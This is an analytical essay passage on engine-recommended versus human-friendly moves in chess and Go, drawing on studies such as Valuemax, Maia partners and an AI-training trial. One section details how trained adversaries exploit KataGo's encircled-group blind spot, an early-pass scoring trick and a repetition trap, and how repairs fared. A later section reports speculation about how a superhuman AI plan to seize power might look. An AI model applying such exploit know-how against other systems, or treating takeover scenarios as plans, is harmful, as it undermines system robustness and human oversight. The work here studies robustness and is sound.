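The teams nevertheless won 13 games, drew four and lost four against computer opponents rated close to the human player, a score of 71%. The players' average trust in their partner was 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Nargund and colleagues didn't have the same people play alone, so it is unclear how much Maia contributed. But the players did get good results while unsure what their partner was trying to do.

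Some players preferred being the hand because it narrowed their options when there were too many. The brain had to choose a piece and also predict what the partner would do with it, which one player called "double thinking". Hamade and colleagues' agents face the same task, but they can consult a model of the partner.

### When the partner is a program

Hamade and colleagues did not test with human partners, a limitation they acknowledge. An agent that plans with Maia's probabilities and then plays alongside Maia has an almost perfect forecast of its partner's play. Its forecast of a person's play would be much less accurate, since the original Maia networks predicted only about half of human moves in the test by Monroe and colleagues. Unlike Maia, a person can also learn during a game, get tired, or change their play after noticing that the strong partner prefers quiet positions.

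Some of these differences would help a team with a human partner. A person might infer the plan behind a good move and continue it, whereas Maia can respond only to the board and would continue a plan only if players at its level usually did. Other differences would hurt the team, for instance if the person assumed a strange move hid a trick and tried to find it.

Cui and colleagues found a case in which a program would have been a misleading substitute for people. They gave the puzzles and explanations from their study of 30 students to o3, an older OpenAI language model that had also written one of the two sets of explanations. These are the average winning chances when the opponent chose, out of three strong replies, the one that the player handled worst:

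| Player | No text | Book's text | o3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38.7% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| Students | 43.7% | 53.1% | 51.3% |

A researcher who tested only o3 would have recommended o3's own text, but the students did slightly better with the children's book. This difference may be chance, but o3 also gained about twice as much as the students did from the book's text and three times as much from its own. Maia imitates people far more closely than a language model does, so it should be a better stand-in for them. Even so, when Narayanan and colleagues replaced simulated players with real ones, the predicted advantage of human-friendly moves did not appear among the strongest players.

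## Which move to recommend: the 2026 experiment with 20 players

Narayanan and colleagues worked out which move an adviser should recommend to a player who has to finish the game alone, unlike the weak partner in tag-team chess. They tested their answer on 500,000 simulated positions and then with 20 club players in 600 games.

### The formula for a single suggestion

Suppose that an adviser may suggest one move in a game and the player always plays it. Everything after that move depends on how the player carries on, so the expected result of move a in position s is the human value of the position it leads to. Call this Q(s,a). Without advice, the player would choose each legal move with some probability P(a), and their expected result would be the weighted average:

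V(s) = Σ P(a) × Q(s,a)

The adviser's contribution is the difference:

gain = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the same whatever the adviser suggests, so the best suggestion is the move with the highest Q. The formula doesn't include the engine's evaluation.

Some invented figures show how far the two can diverge:

| Move | Chance that the player picks it unaided | Expected score if an engine plays on | Expected score if the player plays on |
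|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 52% | 48% |
| B | 30% | 58% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 64% | 44% |

Without advice, this player can expect 49.3%. Suggesting B raises that to 55%, while suggesting C, the engine's choice, lowers it to 44%.

A suggestion can't help a perfect player, who already picks the move with the highest value every time. Other players often pick a move that isn't the best one even for them, and Narayanan and colleagues use the gap between the two moves to find the positions where advice is worth giving. An adviser who knew the whole game in advance would make the one suggestion in the position with the largest gain. During a game, the adviser has to weigh the gain available now against the chance of a larger one later.

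All this depends on knowing the human values. Narayanan and colleagues estimated them with their own human model, a Leela network retrained on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games, drawn equally from every 100-point rating band from 400 to 2800. Like Maia-3, the model gives a probability for each move and the chances of a win, draw and loss for players of a given rating. Valuemax is their name for the strategy of recommending the move with the highest human value.

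### When +90 is better than +150

A player can do a rough version of this calculation without a model of human play. Suppose the engine's top move is worth +150 centipawns, or a 63.5% winning chance on the Lichess curve, but only if the player finds three exact replies in a row. Any mistake leaves the player at −100, or 40.9%. A simpler move is worth +90, or 58.2%, and doesn't require any exact replies.

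A player who finds each reply with a probability of 0.8 finds all three with a probability of 0.8³, or 0.512. The expected score of the engine's move is then 0.512 × 63.5 + 0.488 × 40.9, which is 52.5%. The simpler move's expected score is nearly six percentage points higher, although the engine rates the move 60 centipawns lower.

| Chance of finding each reply | Chance of finding all three | Expected score, engine's move | Expected score, simpler move |
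|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| 80% | 51% | 52.5% | 58.2% |
| 90% | 73% | 57.4% | 58.2% |
| 95% | 86% | 60.2% | 58.2% |

The two moves break even when the chance of finding every reply equals this ratio:

(simpler move − slip) / (engine's move − slip) = (58.2 − 40.9) / (63.5 − 40.9) = 0.767

If the engine's move needs three exact replies, the player has to find each one at least 91.5% of the time. If it needed only one, 77% would be enough, while five would require 95% each.

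The example treats the three replies as equally hard and independent, although two may be obvious and the third nearly impossible. It assumes that a mistake does the same damage wherever it happens, that the opponent always sets all three problems, and that the player needs no care after the simpler move. It also counts some mistakes twice, because the Lichess curve comes from people's games, so the 63.5% already includes the effect of their ordinary errors from a +150 position.

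The choice of curve has little effect on the break-even point. Grandmasters in slow games convert advantages so much better that +150 gives them an expected score of about 76%, according to the curve in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*. Using that curve in the example raises the break-even point only from 91.5% to 92.4%. But it doubles the loss from a wrong choice. A grandmaster who found each reply only 80% of the time would lose 12 points by playing the engine's move.

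For weak players in fast games, the curve is much flatter. *How Opening Advantages Translate into Results in Online Games*, a post on Lichess, compared the evaluation at move 10 with the result in 3,000 games for each of several ratings and time controls. In games with one minute per player, 1200-rated players who were ahead by the equivalent of six pawns scored only about 60%, while the standard Lichess curve predicts 90%.

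### Half a million simulated positions

Narayanan and colleagues first tested Valuemax without people. They took 100,000 random positions from Lichess games at each of five ratings, from 800 to 2400. In each position they tried the move the person had played, Stockfish's choice and Valuemax's choice. The human model then played the game out 64 times after each move, taking both sides at the original player's rating.

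Valuemax scored best at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's move was more than two percentage points for players rated 800 and shrank to about 0.3 for players rated 2400. A lead of two percentage points is worth about 14 extra Elo points for the rest of that game, and a lead of 0.3 is worth about two Elo points. The decline makes sense because Valuemax gains only from allowing for mistakes, and stronger players make fewer.

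These gains are averages over all kinds of positions. In many positions, the engine's move is also the easiest to play, or several moves are about equally good. A two-point average could come from a few positions where the choice matters a lot.

The test is partly circular, because the same network recommended the moves and then played out the games. The results show that the network can predict which positions it will handle well. They apply to people only to the extent that the network makes the same mistakes people do.

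Both sides in the simulated games make mistakes, so a move can have a high human value because it is easy for the player or because it is hard for the opponent. In the tag-team experiments, tricking the weak opponent gained more than helping the weak partner. Narayanan and colleagues did not separate the two effects, so we cannot credit all of their gains to simpler moves.

### When the engine keeps helping

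The formula for a single suggestion assumes that the player finishes the game alone. Narayanan and colleagues also simulated full games in which the adviser suggested a move whenever the expected improvement exceeded a threshold, so a lower threshold meant more frequent help. They simulated 2,560 games for each combination of strategy, threshold and rating.

Valuemax's moves were better than Stockfish's when help was rare, but worse when help was frequent. For players rated 800, Valuemax stayed ahead when the adviser chose up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it stayed ahead only when the adviser chose up to about 5% of the moves, or two in a 40-move game.

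The example with three exact replies shows why the order reverses. If the adviser chooses a share h of the player's later moves and always gets them right, a player who finds 80% of the replies alone will get each one right with probability h + (1 − h) × 0.8. This reaches the break-even point of 91.5% when the adviser chooses about 58% of the moves. For a player who finds 90% alone, the adviser needs to choose only 15%. A strong player who gets frequent help can therefore do better with the sharp move, because the adviser will choose many of the replies it requires.

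An engine that comments on every move during a training session should therefore recommend different moves from one that gives a single hint. Narayanan and colleagues don't have an exact method for the cases in between. Their version with repeated help still evaluates positions as if the player will continue alone, and these estimates become less accurate the more often the adviser steps in.

Narayanan and colleagues also looked at the positions where Valuemax intervened when it chose about 5% of the moves. For players rated 800, positions with an especially weak enemy king were about 19 percentage points more common among the interventions than among other positions. For players rated 2400, this difference was not among the ten largest. Beginners seem to need the most help with finishing an attack, which stronger players can already do. This is only a correlation, since Valuemax does not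 use king safety or any other named concept to choose its moves.

### Twenty club players

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 players through local chess clubs. After conversion to a common online scale, seven had ratings of 800 to 1600, six of 1600 to 2000, and seven of 2000 to 2400. Each played 30 games, ten for each strategy, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move.

The players never saw a recommendation. They took over the game after the chosen move had been played and continued against the human model, which was set to the rating of the position. The experiment tested how well they could play on after a move, but not whether they could find, check or explain it.

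Narayanan and colleagues chose atypical positions because the average differences in the simulations were so small that measuring them with people would have taken tens of thousands of games. They used only positions where they expected Valuemax to beat both Stockfish's move and the human model's usual play by at least 20 percentage points, and picked 20 of these at random for each of the five ratings. A predicted gain of 20 points is nearly ten times the average at a rating of 800 and more than 60 times the average at 2400.

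| Players' rating | Result of the human study | Average gain over Stockfish's move in random simulated positions |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1600 | Valuemax clearly better, by more than 35 points over Stockfish's move | More than 2 points at 800 |
| 1600–2000 | Valuemax clearly better | Between those at 800 and 2400 |
| 2000–2400 | No difference between Valuemax and Stockfish's move | About 0.3 points at 2400 |

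Among players rated below 2000, Valuemax beat both Stockfish's move and the ordinary human move (p < 0.001 for both). The study is therefore good evidence that the engine's best move is bad advice for club players in some positions. It doesn't show that they would gain anything close to 35 points from Valuemax's moves in an ordinary position. The simulations are a better guide to ordinary positions, and the gain in them was about two points or less.

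### Why the gain disappeared above 2000

The model had predicted a gain of at least 20 points for the strongest group too. One likely reason it failed is how the positions were selected. Choosing the largest predicted gains from 100,000 positions also picks out the positions where the prediction is most wrong. If Narayanan and colleagues judged each position by its 64 simulated games, chance could shift the difference between two moves by about nine points in a typical close position, and by 20 points in about one such position in a hundred. At 2400, where real differences are tiny, much of the selection would consist of such errors.

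Another reason may be that strong players calculate. The human model plays without search, and networks without search often fail in long forced sequences. The model may therefore have predicted that a 2200-rated player would go wrong after Stockfish's move, when a real player of that strength could work out the follow-up. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that their simulations undervalued Stockfish's moves for strong players and overvalued them for weak ones. They also note that strong human players are especially hard to model.

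The result also doesn't show that the two kinds of advice are equally good above 2000. Seven players each played ten games per strategy, and with only 70 games per strategy, the difference has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points. A real advantage of 20 points would probably have shown up, but one of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The choice of opponent may have favoured Valuemax at all levels. The players faced the same network that had picked Valuemax's moves, and it could have picked moves that it answers badly itself but that a human might answer well. Repeating the games against a much stronger opponent would show how much of the gain remains when such moves are answered well.

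### Later moves after a revealed best move

A larger experiment gives independent evidence that players can struggle after an engine's move. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a study of about 300 players, 36 of them with official titles, from 55 countries. They played full games. In some games, the program revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only announced that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

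Showing players the best move at a critical moment and only alerting them that the moment was critical were both better than no help. Showing the move improved that move, but players then took longer over their next moves and made more mistakes, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. An alert alone helped less at the critical moment but improved the moves that followed, because players had slowed down and thought. For expert players, alerts alone gave more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move.

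The weaker play after a revealed move has two possible causes. The engine's move may have led to positions that the players couldn't handle, in which case a simpler move would help. Or the players may have stopped thinking once they had the answer. One participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the suggestions "without calculating", which a simpler suggestion wouldn't fix. An experiment that revealed the engine's move in some games and Valuemax's in others could distinguish between these causes.

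### How much one or two engine moves can gain

Narayanan and colleagues compared single suggested moves at random moments. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* measured how much the timing of help matters. Its purpose was to quantify cheating in chess, where a little secret help can distort a result. Two copies of Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other, and White got a few moves from a full-strength engine.

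| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.51 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.59 |
| One well-timed move | 0.71 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.82 |

One excellent move at a random moment gave the weakened engine no measurable benefit, but one at the right moment helped about as much as 150 extra Elo points. People would gain less because they waste more of an advantage than the engine does. After adjusting for this, the study estimates that a person would score about 0.63 with one well-timed move.

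Even that estimate is 12 points above the score without help, while the choice between Stockfish's move and Valuemax's in a random position changes the score by about two points at most. For a coach or training program that gives only a few hints, timing should therefore take priority over the choice of move. The choice still matters when help is well timed. In the simulations with repeated help, Valuemax gave help only when the predicted gain was large enough, and it did better than Stockfish's moves at every rating as long as help was rare.

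### A procedure for choosing between candidate moves

Using an engine during a rated game is cheating, so what follows is for preparing openings, reviewing finished games and coaching. Players can practise the reasoning this way, then use it during games with their own estimates.

1. Have the engine list its best four or five moves, and convert the evaluations to expected scores. Drop any move that costs more than about five percentage points. Near equality that is roughly 55 centipawns, but in a winning position it can be several pawns.
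2. After each remaining move, look at the opponent's most natural replies and the most dangerous one. Count how often the player would then have only one good answer. If the second-best answer also keeps the advantage, it doesn't count.
3. Estimate how likely the player is to find each of these answers, and multiply the chances. Maia Chess has an analysis page that shows how likely people at different ratings are to play each move, next to Stockfish's view of it. Without such a tool, hide the engine's line and try to find the answers first, because they look much easier once they are on the screen.
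4. Work out the break-even ratio from the expected scores of the simpler move, the engine's move and the likely slip. Recommend the engine's move only if the chance of finding every answer is higher than that.
5. If the two moves come out within about two points of each other, treat them as equal and choose the type of position that the player knows better.

The five-point and two-point limits are rough. The first keeps moves that a player could reasonably prefer, and the second is about the size of the average gain at 800 and of the typical tilt in Park's opening positions. A human model that forecasts wins, draws and losses can replace the third and fourth steps, because its forecast already includes the chance of a mistake. It will be most useful to club players. Maia-3 predicts moves less well for players above 2800 on Lichess, and a long engine analysis may be a better guide for them.

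A model of one player would in principle be better than a model of everyone with the same rating, and Narayanan and colleagues expect such personalisation to help. The benefit may be small for strong players. When Carlson added a description of each player's style to Matilda, its fit to the moves of players rated 2500 to 2900 improved by less than 0.5%. Earlier researchers raised Maia's accuracy by four to five percentage points by retraining it on one person's games, but they needed at least 5,000 games. A coach who knows that a pupil misses knight forks can make a similar adjustment in the third step.

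The clock also changes the third step. *How the Evaluation and Clock impact Results of Blitz Games* compared evaluations, remaining time and results in Lichess games with three minutes per player. With two minutes left, players converted advantages about as well as with three. Results moved sharply towards 50% only in the last 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the players' level. For players rated 2200 with under five seconds left, whether the position was objectively won or lost hardly affected the result. So a player with a minute left can still trust the usual estimates, but one with ten seconds should avoid anything that needs an exact reply.

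In winning positions the procedure nearly always favours the simpler move. *Why You Shouldn't Always Trust The Engine*, by a chess coach, gives an example in which White is far ahead and has three options. A queen check starts a forced mate in seven. Taking a rook looks safe but lets Black draw by perpetual check. Exchanging queens leads to an easily won ending. The engine's list would rule out the rook capture but put the mate first. On the Lichess curve, the mate and the exchange are both worth nearly 100%, so the player gives up almost nothing by exchanging queens and doesn't have to find seven accurate moves.

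In losing positions, the coach does the opposite and looks for moves that make the opponent's task hard. He would rather be ten pawns down with queens on the board than three down in a quiet ending that he is sure to lose. The Lichess curve puts the chance of winning at 2% in the first case and 25% in the second, so he is trusting his experience over the average. The same procedure can also work here if the player counts the exact replies the opponent will need.

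### Do simpler moves slow down learning?

Someone who always takes the simpler move may never learn to handle the harder one. Narayanan and colleagues concede that Valuemax accounts only for the current game and could keep learners away from positions they would learn from.

The best evidence that help can slow learning comes from a 12-week trial with more than 200 chess-club students, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. All the students played training games on the same platform. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, which sets out the trial's design, everyone got an alert at critical moments, and an explanation afterwards if they had missed the best move. Half the students also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

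The students with the button played better during training but learned less. Their performance without help improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, compared with 64% for the others. Students with the button also finished 24% fewer games. They pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. The button did less harm to more motivated students, but it harmed stronger players no less than beginners.

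The trial tested the effect of letting students get the answer on request. It did not compare the engine's move with a simpler one. A button that revealed Valuemax's move would probably have done similar damage, since students would still have skipped finding a move themselves. The objection therefore applies to most advice given during play, whichever move the adviser picks.

A simpler move may even teach more in some positions. A player who follows the engine into a line they don't understand, and blunders two moves later, mostly learns that the line was too hard. After a simpler move, the same player can practise a plan to the end. But Go professionals improved by studying engine moves that were hard for them at first, and Shin and colleagues found that their replies got better even when opponents left the engine's preferred line. These were full-time players, though, who could study one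 position for hours. Nobody has yet compared how much players learn from the two kinds of recommendation.

In the trial, asking for help harmed learning when the problem was difficult but within the student's reach. Help with trivial or hopelessly hard problems had little effect. The same distinction can guide the choice between the two moves in the earlier example. A player who finds each of the three replies 90% of the time gives up less than one percentage point by trying the engine's move, a small loss for useful practice. One who finds each reply 70% of the time gives up nearly ten points and will go wrong in two games out of three. In a training game the points don't matter, so the first player should try the engine's move, with an alert but no answer, and look at the engine's line afterwards. The second will probably learn more from the simpler move for now.

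## KataGo's blind spot: a superhuman program making errors people can see

The break-even calculation for a simpler move allows for the player's mistakes but assumes that the engine has judged the position correctly. In Go, researchers have found positions that KataGo badly misjudges, even though a novice could see the danger. They did this by training opponents that are good at nothing except beating KataGo.

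### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to novices

KataGo trained by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing randomly against an early version of KataGo, then played later versions and versions that searched more.

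The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. KataGo then lost on a scoring rule for computer Go, under which stones that people would concede as dead still spoil the territory around them. Wang and colleagues blocked such passes and trained a second adversary, which beat KataGo on the board. These are its results against KataGo without the block:

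| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes stronger than any human at about 128 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

The adversary plays badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, which ranked it at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't describe this circle because they put all players on a single scale.

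### The encircled group

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring in time and loses all of it, which usually decides the game.

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player on the research team, explains one such game in *Game analysis*. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance was above 90% by move 9. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move, but he knew what to look for, which makes a trap seem easier to spot.

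KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning give little warning, typically staying above 99% for most of the game. In a second game, the estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250. It then went back above 99% and down again twice before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

A computer found the plan, but people can explain it and carry it out. Pelrine learned it by studying the adversary's games, then used it without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the strongest bot available there, a version of KataGo unconnected with the researchers. He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. In his match against KataGo, Shin Jinseo had received two stones.

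### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

KataGo's developer gives a likely reason in a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*. The network seems to have learned to judge whether a group is safe by using a simple method to count the empty points available to the group. This works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so the network had little pressure in training to learn a harder method that also handles rings. A simple count could fail if it passes a running total from each stone to the next, because the total stops at the last stone in an ordinary chain but could go round a ring and count the same points twice.

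Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few differed strongly in layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same activations.

Search can correct the error only if it follows a line far enough to reach the capture. If it stops earlier, the network evaluates the final position and may make the same mistake there. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to save a game it went on to lose. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten. With 50,000 it found a winning move in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

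But the adversary adapted when it trained against deeper search. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. The average was 6.4 moves in wins by an earlier adversary against shallower search. Wang and colleagues also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits for each position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

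### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, the new network won 94.1% of its games against the original adversary even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

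Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tried two repairs of their own. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. If the convolutional design had caused the blind spot, a transformer should not have had it. In each case they trained a new adversary against the repaired program:

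| Program | KataGo's or its replacement's visits | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries won by capturing rings. The rows can't be used to rank the repairs, because some adversaries trained for longer than others. More search still helped the defender, and the adversary in the first row won only 27% of its games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*.

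The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds was trained against the final program from them. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. The researchers think that a program trained against a large enough collection of attacks might become safe.

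Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 network by getting it to give up two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to recapture one stone, but doing so would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. This adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, though it did much worse against deeper search.

A newer design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers looks promising but has passed only an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) started games from 24 positions that already contained a ring and had their programs play on against Wang and colleagues' adversary. The adversary beat their purely convolutional network 70.4% of the time and the mixed one 23.9%. But the adversary had not trained against the mixed network, and KataGo's repaired networks had also resisted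 old adversaries before losing to new ones.

In August 2026, KataGo's developers released new networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a site that analyses players' games, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" since switching to them, but gives no results for encircled groups. The win rates from Tseng and colleagues are for networks from 2023 and 2024, so only a test with a newly trained adversary could show whether the latest KataGo still has the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that had it, but they did not rule out that a much deeper one would avoid it.

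### What a strange move is worth

AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake but was sound. When KataGo leaves a surrounded ring undefended, its estimate may be just as confident and its move just as surprising. A person who can't check the continuation therefore can't tell a deep idea from a mistake. They can rely only on the engine's general record, which is excellent but is an average over the usual positions.

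Strength against other players is also an imperfect measure of correctness. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) recounts an earlier test on Awari, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds. A database of perfect play showed that the two top programs, which experts had assumed were almost perfect, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

None of this means that people should reject moves because they look strange. Suppose a player has checked a simpler move, and the engine rates its own choice G percentage points higher. If the engine has misjudged the position, its move is really L points worse than the simpler one. If e is the chance of such a misjudgement, following the engine pays on average as long as

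e < G / (G + L)

The table takes L as 60 points, a loss large enough to turn most won games into lost ones:

| Engine's claimed advantage for its move | Follow the engine if the chance of misjudgement is below |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6% |
| 4 points | 6.3% |
| 10 points | 14% |
| 30 points | 33% |

In an ordinary position, the chance of such a large misjudgement is probably well below 1.6%, so a player who can play on after the engine's move should follow it even for one extra point. In a position with a huge group that may not be safe, the chance could plausibly be a few percent, and the simpler move is better if the engine rates the two about equal.

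### How rare are these positions?

Defenders of the engine can reply that such positions almost never arise in ordinary play. The developer's figure of 99.9% supports this, and he adds that rings are so rare in professional games that it is hard to find enough natural examples for training. Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before them. The weakness is therefore unlikely to affect someone who uses KataGo to study a normal opening.

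But this reply fails against an opponent who knows the trick. Pelrine could create the position in nearly every game, so its rarity in other people's games did not protect the bot. The reply also covers only known weaknesses. The early pass and the gift of two stones were unrelated to rings, and nobody knows how many others remain. The adversaries had to search hard to find weaknesses, which suggests that ordinary players will seldom run into them, but a player who does can't rely on the engine's estimate to reveal the problem.

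### A second engine or a move one can check

Checking a move with a second engine helps most when that engine works differently from the first. If each engine misjudged one position in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one position in a million. If all their errors had the same cause, both would be wrong in one position in 1,000, and the second engine would catch none of the first one's mistakes.

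Go engines seem to lie somewhere between these extremes. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong engine. But Pelrine used the same plan to beat Leela Zero, even at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have used such attacks to beat ELF OpenGo and two more engines. Engines that learned from similar self-play can easily share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though disagreement is still a reason to look more closely. Another useful check is to let one engine search longer and watch whether its estimate swings, although the five positions with a billion visits show that this can fail.

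A simpler move gives the player something to check without trusting the engine's evaluation. In the encircled-group positions, a player can often work out whether a group can escape capture by counting empty points and trying the opponent's replies. A move that connects the group to stones that are certainly safe leaves much less to check. The player may still be wrong about the rest of the board, so they should first use the usual procedure for choosing between candidate moves to make sure that the safe move loses little.

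An early version of KataGo shows how such moves can help. The adversary's win rate against this version began to fall partway through training, while it was beating much stronger versions. Pelrine's team looked at a small sample of games and concluded that the early version played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group even though the program had not detected the trap. The adversary had also been adapting to the stronger versions, which may explain part of the difference. The extra defensive moves lost the early version only a few points in games that it was winning by a large margin.

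## Whether the lesson carries over to advice from other AI systems

A Go player who connects a group to safe stones can check the move without trusting KataGo, because the rules define what counts as a capture. People also take advice from AI systems about medicine, business and research, where few such rules exist. If the best advice in those fields is also hard to understand, a simpler option that is nearly as good should be worth having. This depends on what superhuman advice will look like and on whether anyone can measure how much worse the simpler option is.

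### Would people understand a superhuman plan?

Several writers have used board games to guess how people will experience plans made by machines that outperform them at everything. In *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ted Sanders expects the plans to look familiar. (ANI is AI that is good at one task, and AGI would be good at all of them.) AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. It controls the centre, protects its king and attacks weaknesses, as people do, but more effectively and consistently. Sanders expects the same of an AI that advises on making paperclips. It would suggest good equipment, cheap metals and factories near their suppliers, and would beat a management consultant by applying these ideas better.

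The argument depends on what counts as comprehensible. Sanders calls a move comprehensible if an expert can give pros and cons that make it a leading candidate, even if the expert can't say why it is better than another. Most of AlphaZero's moves probably pass that test. But it is a weak test of whether people can explain a move, and it doesn't test whether they can find the move, check it or continue the game after it. Press and Golubev's test was stricter, because a motif had to distinguish the two moves being compared.

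Chess is also a favourable example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, replied to Sanders that a weaker mind is at a greater disadvantage in richer and less familiar domains. He argued that a superintelligence could not beat a short computer program at tic-tac-toe, while modern Russia could overrun the eleventh-century world with tanks. He thinks chess is closer to tic-tac-toe. Another reader suggested that AlphaZero found no secret shortcuts in chess because there are none. A third pointed to Go, where engines open with moves that people used to consider bad.

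These replies make it plausible that a superhuman system's advantage grows as the domain becomes more complex. They offer less evidence about whether people could understand what had beaten them. An eleventh-century general would need little teaching to understand what a tank does, and Go players have adopted many of the engines' openings. Sanders's view is therefore more convincing for ideas that people have time to study afterwards than for a first encounter.

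Some contributors to the forum LessWrong expect an AI's winning plans to look stupid, as the ugly moves of older chess engines did when they beat people. In their view, a plan to seize power might begin with phone calls offering free mayonnaise, and nobody would take it seriously until it had worked. But the ugly moves were a weakness of those engines, which won because they calculated so well. Later programs play more attractively. A plan that depends on many people's reactions is also fragile. If it has 20 steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan works 36% of the time, so a capable planner would normally look for something more reliable.

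The program that beat KataGo while playing like a beginner is better evidence for this view. It found a winning strategy by practising against a copy of KataGo. People who finish video games at record speed by exploiting bugs also rely on extensive practice with an exact copy of the game. A planner could rarely rehearse a real-world plan so thoroughly.

Others on LessWrong think tablebases are the better guide. In the 262-move win, for instance, White seems to make no progress for dozens of moves. The argument draws on the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, who holds that people set subgoals because they can't calculate very much. A machine that can plan all the way to the final goal doesn't need subgoals, so its plan may not break into parts that a person can hold in mind.

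However, a tablebase comes from listing every position, and nobody can list every possible state of a company or a disease. A planner that can't list everything has to generalise, and people may be able to learn some of its generalisations. But the generalisations may also be unreadable, as Stockfish's neural network is, so this reply doesn't guarantee that people could follow the planner's advice.

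Griffiths's example of the Rubik's cube is more encouraging. Every position has a solution of at most 20 moves, but these shortest solutions have little visible structure, and a computer looks them up in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but they can solve any cube using memorised sequences and intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. So a problem can have a good solution that people can follow even if they can't follow the best one. With the cube, anyone can also count the difference between the two, which is about 30 moves.

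### Four things that board games provide

People can seldom make that count outside games. Board games have fixed rules, a trusted score for every option, easy replay and an adviser with no stake in the choice. The procedure for choosing between candidate moves relies on all four.

The trusted score is probably the hardest to do without, because nobody can otherwise tell how much weaker the simpler option is. In the earlier break-even example, the simpler move was worth 58.2%, and the player needed to find each of three exact replies at least 91.5% of the time to justify the engine's move. If the simpler move could be worth anything from 53.2% to 63.2%, the break-even point could be anywhere from 82% to 99.6%. A player who finds each reply 85% of the time, or even 99% of the time, then couldn't tell from the calculation which move to choose. An uncertainty of five points either way would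 be small for most medical or business decisions. Even KataGo's scores, which players had good reason to trust, were sometimes wrong by far more.

In comments on an Asimov Press essay about scientific discoveries that people can't understand, one reader wrote that a chess program proves its strength by winning, but an AI that calls a result true for reasons beyond human understanding may have no way to prove it. Another replied that checking is often far easier than discovering. If an AI names a molecule that cures Alzheimer's disease, researchers can test it. But to learn what patients would lose by instead taking a drug that doctors already understand, researchers would have to test both drugs.

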